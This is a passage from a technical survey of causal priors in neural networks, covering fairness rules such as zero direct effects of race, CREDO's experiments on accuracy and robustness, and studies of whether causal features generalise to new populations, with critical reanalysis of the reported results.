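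The fair rule predicts the clerks' decisions less accurately than the rule that uses postcode, with an expected squared error of 1 instead of 0.64. This is not a reason to reject the fair rule when the training data record discriminatory decisions, because the aim is to stop copying them. If the data recorded something like loan defaults, the lost accuracy would be a real drawback.

Replacing race with a constant works less well if race interacts with other inputs. Suppose the clerks took salary into account only for white applicants, so that the rate was $b - s(1 + r)/2$. Setting $r$ to 1 gives salary a slope of −1, setting it to 0 gives −½, and setting it to −1 gives 0. Grabowicz and colleagues object that the choice of constant is arbitrary and may reduce accuracy.

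Edström and colleagues prove that no method can fully avoid this problem. A predictor can ignore a protected attribute $X$ and also keep the slope that a permitted input $W$ has in the data only if

$$\frac{\partial^2}{\partial w\,\partial x} E[Y \mid \text{all direct causes of } Y] = 0$$

In words, the slope on the permitted input must not depend on the protected attribute. When it does, someone has to choose a compromise, and here a penalty is useful. Edström and colleagues first train an ordinary network $f_0$ on all the inputs, then adjust a copy $f$ to minimise

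$$\text{average of } (f - f_0)^2 + \lambda_N \lVert \nabla_N f \rVert_1 + \lambda_A \lVert \nabla_A f - \nabla_A f_0 \rVert_1$$

Here $\nabla_N$ contains the slopes on the forbidden inputs and $\nabla_A$ contains those on the permitted ones. The middle term is a zero prior like CREDO's. The last term stops the permitted inputs from taking over the influence of the forbidden ones. Neither deleting the attribute nor using a zero prior alone can prevent this.

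### Permitted and forbidden paths

Deciding which inputs to permit is harder. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) discusses admissions at Berkeley, where the university admitted a smaller share of women than of men. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjustment for department they had a slightly higher admission rate. Kilbertus and colleagues call the choice of department a resolving variable if one accepts it as a legitimate reason for the gap. A prediction shows unresolved discrimination if the protected attribute affects it along any path that no resolving variable blocks.

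A sceptic forbids every path from the protected attribute to the prediction unless a resolving variable justifies it, while someone with a more benevolent view permits every path except those through a designated proxy, such as a person's name or the language spoken at home.

The dispute is sharpest over education and test scores. The argument for permitting them is that a college needs to know whether applicants can do the work, and a test score is evidence of that regardless of what caused the score. Kancheti and colleagues give college admissions as an example where demographic features may affect the decision through the test score but not directly.

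The case against permitting this is that scores can reflect worse schools, which may themselves result from discrimination. A college that relies on the scores then passes the disadvantage on. Permission can also be abused. Grabowicz and colleagues point out that almost any predictive input could count as a business necessity, and that a permitted path with no limit on its influence can be used for redlining.

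Under their proposed limit, an input may keep the influence it has when race is in the model, but may not gain more when race is removed. Both sides could accept this as a minimum. It rules out the postcode term in the loan model, but it does not settle whether the original influence of a test score was fair. That is a moral and legal question, and a causal graph can make the disagreement precise but not resolve it.

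Someone who wants to remove the effect of bad schools may need the network to use race. Suppose bad schools lower one racial group's scores by 10 points, and scores also depend on a resolving variable such as choice of courses. Kilbertus and colleagues show, for a linear model of this kind, that a predictor without access to the protected attribute must ignore the scores to remove the effect. A predictor with access can add the 10 points back, but race then has a direct effect on the prediction, which violates the zero prior. In the four-variable example, $2x + z + 4w$ gives $W$ a total effect of zero only because its direct effect is 4.

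### No proxy discrimination

Kancheti and colleagues describe a zero direct effect as close to "no proxy discrimination in expectation", a criterion from Kilbertus and colleagues. That criterion requires the average prediction to be the same under $do(P = p)$ for every value $p$ of a proxy $P$, after the other inputs have responded. The intervention is on the proxy instead of on race itself.

A zero slope on the proxy ensures that it has no effect on the prediction if it affects no other input, but generally not otherwise. Suppose a one-unit increase in postcode score raises a child's test score by 0.5 points, and each test point raises the prediction by 2. With a zero slope on postcode, a one-unit increase in postcode score still raises the prediction by 1. The slope on postcode has to be −1 to cancel this.

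*Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) uses a broader definition, which covers any correlate of a protected class that influences the output. The rule $b - s - 0.6p$ fails that test whether or not race affects where people live.

### Can anyone intervene on race?

Kilbertus and colleagues chose proxies partly because interventions on race or gender are hard to imagine, and no randomised trial could perform them. If we ask what a person's income would be had they been of another race, we have to decide whether their parents, neighbourhood and schooling would also be different. We can change the name on a job application, which is a proxy for race, without deciding any of this.

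The doubt applies to total effects, which depend on how education or income would respond to a change of race, but not to the direct effect of race on a network's prediction, because anyone can change the race field and run the network again. A zero direct effect is therefore the easiest fairness rule to define and check, although it leaves out much of what people mean by discrimination.

A direct effect in data is not always evidence of discrimination, either. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025) describes an analysis of intensive care in which minority patients survived more often than others when all other variables were equal. It attributes this to poor access to primary care, which sends minority patients to intensive care with less severe, preventable conditions. If that is right, a zero prior would make a model overestimate their risk of death.

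### What happened when CREDO imposed the rule

Kancheti and colleagues applied zero priors to several datasets about people, and reported disparate impact ratios for three of them. The three tasks are to predict which US defendants will reoffend within two years (COMPAS), who will be admitted to law school, and how much health care a person will use (the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, or MEPS). The effect error below is the typical distance of the learned direct effect from zero. The disparate impact ratio is the rate of favourable predictions for the disadvantaged group divided by the rate for the advantaged group, so 1 means equality.

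| Attribute | Effect error, ordinary | Effect error, CREDO | Ratio, ordinary | Ratio, CREDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: African American | 0.055 | 0.016 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| COMPAS: Asian | 0.092 | 0.018 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| COMPAS: Native American | 0.059 | 0.011 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Law school: gender | 0.0008 | 0.00002 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Law school: race | 0.002 | 0.00001 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| MEPS: race | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

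Accuracy fell only slightly, from 67.90% to 67.09% on COMPAS, from 95.50% to 95.39% on law school admissions and from 86.27% to 86.04% on MEPS. The penalty clearly reduced the effects of the protected attributes, though those effects were already tiny in the law school network. The comparison lacks the obvious alternative, a network that never receives race or gender, whose effect error would be exactly zero.

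The ratios are harder to explain. Kancheti and colleagues define the ratio as the interventional probability $P(\hat Y = 1 \mid do(T = t))$ divided by the same probability for $t'$. If the intervention changes only the race input, and that input has almost no direct effect, the ratio should be almost exactly 1. Yet the law school network has an effect error of 0.00001 for race and a ratio of 0.94.

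A small effect can change a decision close to the threshold, but an effect of that size would change hardly any decisions. The ratio could instead describe total effects, but Kancheti and colleagues had no causal graph for these datasets to calculate them from. They most likely compared the rates of favourable predictions in the actual groups, which is how researchers usually calculate disparate impact. Those rates also reflect differences in the other inputs, so we should expect a ratio below 1 when proxies remain.

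This would also explain why the ratio for Asian defendants fell from 0.95 to 0.84. As with $W$ in the four-variable example, the direct effect may have been offsetting differences in the other inputs. The drop could also be due to chance, because the COMPAS data include very few Asian or Native American defendants.

Even a correct group ratio cannot show whether the remaining gap is unfair. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that two causal graphs can produce the same joint distribution of attributes, features, outcomes and predictions even when only one of them contains unresolved discrimination.

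On the Boston house-price data, Kancheti and colleagues compared CREDO with two standard methods for fair classification, exponentiated gradient and grid search. The protected inputs were the proportions of Black residents and of poorer residents in an area. The parity gap is how much the rate of favourable predictions differs between groups.

| Training | Accuracy | Parity gap | Effect of poorer residents | Effect of Black residents |
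|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.23% | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| CREDO | 86.27% | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Grid search | 86.50% | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 77.50% | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

CREDO narrowed the gap more than grid search did, with almost the same accuracy. Exponentiated gradient narrowed it much further but lost nearly 11 percentage points of accuracy. It also increased the direct effect of the proportion of Black residents, so a smaller gap between groups does not imply a smaller direct effect. CREDO did not fully enforce its rule that the effect of poorer residents should be zero.

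### Newer tests

Edström and colleagues ran a stricter test on COMPAS in 2026. They limited the data to African American and white defendants and tried to remove the direct effects of race, sex and age together while permitting effects through prior offences and charge severity. The table shows averages over 1,000 resampled datasets. The last two columns show the size of the slopes on the protected attributes and the change in the slopes on the permitted inputs.

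| Training | Accuracy | Protected slopes | Change in permitted slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69% | 0.60 | 0 |
| Zero penalty only | 64% | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Both penalties, equal weights | 66% | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Protected attributes set to constants | 63% | 0.00 | 0.34 |

The zero penalty reduced accuracy by about 5 percentage points, compared with less than 1 in the earlier COMPAS test, which constrained only race. Age may account for much of the difference, but the results do not separate the contributions of the three attributes. Using both penalties kept the permitted slopes close to their original values but left the protected attributes with small effects.

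The test also confirms that gradient penalties can mislead for yes-or-no inputs. With both penalties weighted equally, the average slope on sex was only 0.01, but switching a person's recorded sex changed the network's score by an average of 0.11. Edström and colleagues recommend penalising that change directly when it is what matters.

*FairPFN* (2025) instead tries to remove the protected attribute's whole causal effect on the prediction. On synthetic data, its method kept the remaining effect between −0.2 and 0.2 and ranked third on average among seven methods. Testing for the whole effect suits people who object to effects through education or test scores, but anyone doing so on real data would again have to say what else changes when race does.

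## What the experiments show about accuracy, robustness and wrong priors

Forcing race to have no effect on the network's predictions usually lowered accuracy a little, which is unsurprising if race affected the recorded outcomes. A prior that is true of the world can also lower accuracy, depending on which inputs the network receives and how the new cases differ from the training data.

### When a true prior costs accuracy

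Take again the network that predicts $Y$ from $X$ alone, whose confounded slope is 8/3 instead of 2. Let $v$ be the variance of the noise in $Y$. If the slope is $b$ and the constant fits the training data, the expected squared error is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{on data like the training set:} \quad & 1 + v + 2.25\left(b - \tfrac{8}{3}\right)^2 \\
\text{when someone sets } X \text{ at random:} \quad & 2 + v + 2.25\,(b - 2)^2
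\end{aligned}
$$

The second line assumes that $X$ keeps its old mean and variance. Because $X$ no longer carries information about $Z$ and $W$, their combined variance of 2 is added to the error.

The table also includes a third kind of test, in which nobody intervenes on $X$ but the average of $W$ is 3 higher than in the training data.

| Network | Like the training data | $X$ set at random | Average of $W$ raised by 3 |
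|---|---|---|---|
| $X$ only, slope 8/3 | $1 + v$ | $3 + v$ | $2 + v$ |
| $X$ only, true slope 2 | $2 + v$ | $2 + v$ | $11 + v$ |
| $X$ and $Z$, slopes 2 and 0.6 | $0.2 + v$ | $0.2 + v$ | $0.56 + v$ |
| $X$, $Z$ and $W$, slopes 2, 1 and 1 | $v$ | $v$ | $v$ |

With $X$ as the only input, using the true slope raises the error by 1 on familiar data and lowers it by 1 when someone sets $X$ at random. On a mixture of the two, it lowers the average error only when more than half of the cases come from the intervention.

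The true slope does worse in the last column. Raising $W$ by 3 lowers $X$ by 3 and $Y$ by 9, so $Y$ falls by 3 for each unit that $X$ falls. The confounded slope of 8/3 is much closer to this ratio than the true slope is. Learning the correct causal effect therefore helps a network stay accurate when the input itself is changed, but it can make the network less accurate when a hidden cause changes.

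When the network has all three inputs, the true slopes also give the best predictions, so a prior that matches them does not reduce accuracy. It may improve accuracy when data are scarce, because the network has less to learn.

Imposing a slope on a linear network increases its mean squared error on familiar data by the squared gap between the imposed slope and the best predictive slope, multiplied by the variance that remains in the input once the other inputs are fixed. When inputs are strongly correlated, that remaining variance is small, so almost any prior, even a false one, adds little error.

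### How closely CREDO matched its priors

Kancheti and colleagues tested CREDO on twelve benchmark datasets, eight real and four artificial. The artificial ones came from published causal networks with known equations. They trained on 80% of the rows, tested on the rest, and estimated each learned effect curve with the Taylor method of Chattopadhyay and colleagues.

Besides the effect error (a root mean square), the experiments used two measures to compare each curve with its prior. The correlation shows whether the two have the same shape, regardless of steepness. The Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that could join two walkers while each follows one of the curves from end to end without turning back.

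The table shows one input from each of eight datasets. The first three are artificial. SANGIOVESE concerns grape yields, MEHRA rainfall and ASIA breathlessness.

| Dataset and input | Effect error, ordinary | Effect error, CREDO | Correlation, ordinary | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, CREDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANGIOVESE: acid | 0.600 | 0.064 | 0.997 | 82.95% | 82.60% |
| MEHRA: ozone | 0.588 | 0.011 | −0.494 | 80.75% | 82.00% |
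| ASIA: lung cancer | 0.858 | 0.265 | −0.989 | 85.20% | 85.20% |
| AutoMPG: engine displacement | 1.144 | 0.212 | −0.945 | 88.05% | 87.34% |
| Boston: number of rooms | 0.994 | 0.036 | 0.993 | 88.2% | 85.3% |
| Adult: hours worked per week | 0.579 | 0.275 | 0.861 | 80.72% | 81.2% |
| Titanic: age | 0.17 | 0.06 | −0.40 | 80.99% | 81.30% |
| Car Evaluation: safety | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.99 | 99.07% | 97.86% |

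CREDO's penalty clearly works as intended. The correlation with the prior was at least 0.96 in every row, and accuracy changed little except on Boston.

But the effect errors make ordinary training look worse than it was. For acid, the ordinary network's correlation with the prior was 0.997, so its curve was almost a straight line in the right direction and only the steepness differed. Because a classifier's scores have no natural scale, part of the error of 0.600 may be a difference in units. Rows where the ordinary network had the direction wrong, such as ozone and lung cancer, are more convincing.

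SANGIOVESE also provides good evidence about zero effects, which do not depend on units. Potassium has no direct effect on yield in the equations that generated the data. The ordinary network's effect error for potassium was 0.216, and CREDO reduced it to 0.000. CREDO also reduced the error for polyphenols from 0.273 to 0.000.

On real data, the learned effects are checked against the prior itself, so a match is little evidence that they are correct. In an experiment on heart disease, Kancheti and colleagues gave CREDO several different slopes for the effect of cholesterol, and the network matched whichever one they chose, even though at most one of them can be right.

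CREDO did not always match its prior. For the natural direct effect of latitude on rainfall, the effect error rose from 0.309 to 0.400. The prior was an upside-down V, which is harder to match than a straight line.

Some Fréchet distances also got worse, rising from 0.566 to 1.524 for displacement, from 0.181 to 1.951 for crime in the Boston data, and from 0.062 to 0.991 for the controlled direct effect of ozone. The 0.991 for ozone is hard to believe because the effect error is only 0.011. If the curves have 1,000 points, that error means they differ by at most 0.35 at any input value, and a Fréchet distance cannot exceed the largest such difference. The two measures probably use different scales, so the Fréchet distances are weak evidence even where they favour CREDO.

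Kancheti and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, which matters most for the small datasets. Boston has 506 rows, and the published percentages are consistent with a test set of 102 areas. The ordinary network classified 90 of these correctly and CREDO 87, so the largest accuracy loss in the table is a difference of three areas. The gain on Titanic is about one passenger. True or plausible priors do not appear to have reduced accuracy much in these tests, but the tests were too small to measure the effect precisely.

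### Noisy inputs

The paper's main evidence for robustness comes from adding random noise to the test inputs:

| Variance of the noise | AutoMPG, ordinary | AutoMPG, CREDO | SANGIOVESE, ordinary | SANGIOVESE, CREDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 86.07% | 84.80% | 73.15% | 73.95% |
| 0.5 | 79.74% | 83.54% | 61.60% | 63.20% |
| 1.0 | 68.35% | 79.74% | 55.45% | 56.00% |

CREDO's gain of 11 percentage points on AutoMPG under strong noise amounts to only nine cars. The percentages fit a test set of 79 cars, of which CREDO got 63 right and the ordinary network 54. Under weak noise, CREDO got one fewer car right than the ordinary network. The SANGIOVESE gains are all below two percentage points on 2,000 cases, and chance could explain them.

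Kancheti and colleagues attribute the robustness to CREDO's correct causal effects. But this kind of noise changes a car's recorded weight, not the car itself, so its fuel economy stays the same. A network does better on this test by reacting less to errors in its inputs, which has little to do with whether it has learned how weight affects fuel economy.

A more ordinary explanation fits the AutoMPG result, namely that a network can be more sensitive to noise when correlated inputs have opposing effects. In the ordinary network, a larger engine increased predicted fuel economy and greater weight reduced it. Heavy cars tend to have large engines, so the two effects partly cancelled on real cars. CREDO made both effects negative. To see how this can reduce sensitivity to noise, suppose two inputs $a$ and $b$ are always equal in clean data, so the scores $2a - b$ and $(a + b)/2$ agree on every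 case. If we add independent noise of variance $\tau^2$ to each input, the noise in the first score has variance $5\tau^2$, while the noise in the second has variance only $0.5\tau^2$.

Spreading the weight over correlated inputs would therefore help against noise regardless of what the inputs cause. A stronger penalty on large weights might do the same without any prior. All the networks used some weight decay, but the experiment includes no comparison with a stronger penalty.

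### Inputs outside the training range

Two further tests measured predictions outside the range of the training data. The networks were trained on $\log(1 + 2x)$ for $x$ between 0 and 1 and tested on $x$ between 1 and 2. The squared error was 0.094 with ordinary training and 0.073 with CREDO. A straight line continuing from $x = 1$ with the correct slope of 2/3 would have an error of about 0.005, so the network trained with CREDO evidently did not match its prior well at the edge of the training range.

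For $\sin(x) + e^y$, the networks were trained with $y$ between 0 and 1 and tested with $y$ between 1 and 2. The error was 21.75 with ordinary training and 20.29 with CREDO. Both are very poor, since always predicting the average outcome in the training range would give an error of about 10.6, unless the published figures use another scale. CREDO did better than ordinary training in both tests, but neither shows that a causal prior makes a network reliable outside its training range.

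### What happens when the prior is wrong

Accuracy gives some warning of a false prior, but not much. On MEPS, the survey of health care use, Kancheti and colleagues imposed several slopes for race:

| Imposed slope for race | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 86.27% |
| 0 | 86.04% |
| −2 | 85.00% |
| 2 | 83.50% |
| 3 | 83.40% |

At a slope of 3, the model classifies about 90 fewer of the 3,166 people correctly, too many to attribute to chance in a single test set. This loss of accuracy is still small for such an extreme prior. If the slope applies to the log-odds, a difference of one unit in the race input multiplies a person's predicted odds of high health care use by about 20. An institution willing to lose three percentage points of accuracy to impose a causal constraint would accept this prior.

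The search over slopes for $X$ in the four-variable example, where the true slope of 2 gave the highest accuracy, is even weaker evidence. All eleven slopes between 1 and 3 gave accuracies between 86.35% and 87.60%, a range of 25 cases in 2,000. Kancheti and colleagues conclude that accuracy rises as the assumed slope approaches the true one. That holds between 1.6 and 2, but slopes of 1 and 1.2 both gave higher accuracy than 1.6. If the slope had no effect on accuracy, 2 would still score highest about one time in eleven.

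Even a correct prior may be unnecessary. In the Car Evaluation dataset, which is used to predict whether buyers would find a car acceptable, safety is strongly correlated with the outcome, and ordinary training learned its effect almost perfectly. CREDO further reduced the already tiny error in the learned effect, but accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Kancheti and colleagues describe this as a case where CREDO is not needed, though they think such cases are uncommon in real data.

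### Tests by other researchers

No independent group appears to have published a replication of CREDO. Zhang and colleagues include a similar penalty on derivatives, also with a margin of error, in their causality-informed network, but they do not repeat CREDO's experiments.

*Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (the AHCE paper), by a group that overlaps with CREDO's, comes closest to rerunning the CREDO experiments. CREDO did worse than an ordinary network on the Sachs data, mostly because of two proteins. Its error was 3.81 for PKA and 2.87 for Erk, compared with 2.19 and 0.63 for the ordinary network. CREDO was more accurate on some of the other proteins, such as Raf (0.02 compared with 0.11). The result probably depends on which priors CREDO received, since the data determine any slopes the priors don't cover.

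### Causal features in new populations

Kancheti and colleagues also argue that a network with correct causal relationships should generalise better to new populations, because causes work the same way everywhere. Their experiments do not test this on natural shifts. The largest test of the general idea, which looked at which inputs a model should use, did not support it.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, used 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset was already divided into domains, such as racial groups or places, so they could train a model on some and test it on another. For each task, they classified the inputs by their causal relationship to the outcome, using published research and expert advice. In predicting diabetes, for example, they classified education and former smoking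 as causes and high blood pressure as a consequence. They called obesity "arguably causal", because diabetes treatment can also add weight.

They then trained boosted trees, neural networks and other models on each set of inputs, choosing settings by accuracy in the training domains. In all 16 tasks, models with every available input were more accurate than models with only the causes, in both the training domains and the new one. The models with only the causes also lost at least as much accuracy when moved to the new domain. Adding consequences of the outcome to the causes also improved accuracy in the new domain.

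Two specialised methods, invariant risk minimisation and risk extrapolation, typically performed about as well as standard models trained on the causal inputs. Invariant risk minimisation looks for features whose best classifier is the same in every training domain, while risk extrapolation penalises differences in error between domains. Only eight tasks had enough training domains to try such methods.

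In theory, a causal model has the smallest worst-case error, though not necessarily good average accuracy, if it includes all the direct causes of the outcome and only the inputs change. In the four-variable example, if someone fixes $X$ at 10, far above its usual average of 4, a network with the true slope of 2 still has an error of $2 + v$, while one with the confounded slope has an error of $18 + v$. Nastl and Hardt accept this theory but dispute that its assumptions hold in data like theirs. In their own simulations, causal features also performed better only under strong shifts.

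The study's causal models were at a disadvantage because a cautious list of causes can be very short. The list for predicting deaths in hospital contained five of 7,491 inputs. CREDO keeps every input and only changes the slopes, so it should lose less information. The study is therefore evidence against choosing inputs by whether they are causes, but only indirect evidence about CREDO.

### Why the causal features lost

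Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that many of the supposed causes were not stable. In the three tasks with the largest gaps, several causal inputs were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most. In predicting income, these included race and place of birth. Many of the non-causal inputs hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues suggest that Nastl and Hardt misclassified some inputs or that hidden confounders distorted the relationships.

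They add a simulation in which causal features do win. The outcome is

$$y = ax + s\,(b \cdot r) + \text{noise}$$

where $x$ is the causal feature, $r$ a set of features they call non-causal, and $s$ is 1 in training. When $s$ is still 1 in the test, the model with all the features does better. When $s$ is −1, the model with $x$ alone does better.

If $x$ and $r$ are independent with mean zero, the noise has variance 1, and $b \cdot r$ has variance $B$, the expected error is $1 + (1 - s)^2B$ with all the features and $1 + s^2B$ with $x$ alone. The two are equal at $s = 0.5$, so dropping $r$ reduces the expected error only if the relation to $r$ loses more than half its strength.

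The simulation shows the value of stable features rather than of causal ones, because the features $r$ appear in the equation that produces $y$ and so would normally count as causes whose effect reverses. The reply explains how Nastl and Hardt could get their result without contradicting the theory, but it offers little reassurance to anyone choosing inputs in practice, since careful researchers consulted the literature and still ended up with unstable causes.

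In *When Shift Happens* (2025), Reddy (who also worked on CREDO), Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues blame hidden confounders that differ between populations. In their illustration, $Y$ rises with $X$ within every population, but a hidden cause shifts from one population to the next, so a regression on the pooled data gives a negative slope. Invariant risk minimisation and similar methods produced the same error.

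Adding summaries of each population's inputs, such as the mean and spread of $X$, recovered the right direction. Adding an input that carried information about the hidden cause improved the predictions further. Reddy and colleagues prove that under such shifts a model has to learn relationships specific to each population rather than only invariant ones.

The same thing happens in the four-variable example when the average of $W$ rises by 3. Imposing the true slope on a network that receives only $X$ raises its error from $2 + v$ to $11 + v$. Giving the network $Z$, which carries information about $W$, cuts the error to $0.56 + v$ and makes the slope on $X$ correct without a prior. Where such an input is available, adding it is a better first step than imposing a penalty.

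*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) introduces cDEEP, a model that predicts intensive care outcomes from their direct causes alone, and proves that this restriction is optimal in the worst case under its assumptions. In the experiments, a version that used all the variables did even better than the causes-only version and beat the comparison methods in most cases. The paper presents this as support for cDEEP, but the result weakens the case for restricting the inputs to causes.

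### Using a few cases from the new population

Hospitals and banks often have only a few labelled cases from the population they care about. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) examines when causal knowledge helps in that situation. For example, a model of skin cancer could use only the causes of the disease, or it could also use a symptom that may look different in the new population. The causal graph narrows the choice to a few candidate models, and the labelled cases from the new population are used to choose among them.

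For linear regression, they prove that whether causal knowledge helps depends on the margin, meaning how much worse the other candidates are than the best one in the new population. With $n$ new cases and $k$ candidates, causal knowledge can help if the margin is at least on the order of $\log k / n$, there are plenty of old data, and the inputs have not shifted too far. Below that margin, no algorithm can reliably exploit the candidates, even with unlimited old data. Large changes in the causal mechanisms produce large margins, which agrees with Nastl and Hardt's simulations.

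Their procedure also guards against a bad set of candidates. It trains a plain model on half of the new cases and rejects any candidate whose predictions differ too much from that model's. If it rejects every candidate, it returns the plain model. Otherwise, it combines the remaining candidates using the other half of the cases, dropping the weaker ones as it goes. Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new cases can require a much larger margin, of the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 100 cases, and ignoring constants, that is 0.1 instead of 0.01.

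The same reasoning applies to choosing between an ordinary network and one trained with a causal prior. In the example with $X$ as the only input, the true slope is better by 1 when someone sets $X$ at random and worse by 9 when the average of $W$ rises by 3. Differences that large should show up in a modest sample of new cases. Detecting a difference of only 0.01 between the two networks would take a sample about 100 times as large as detecting a difference of 1, but choosing the wrong network would then hardly affect the predictions.
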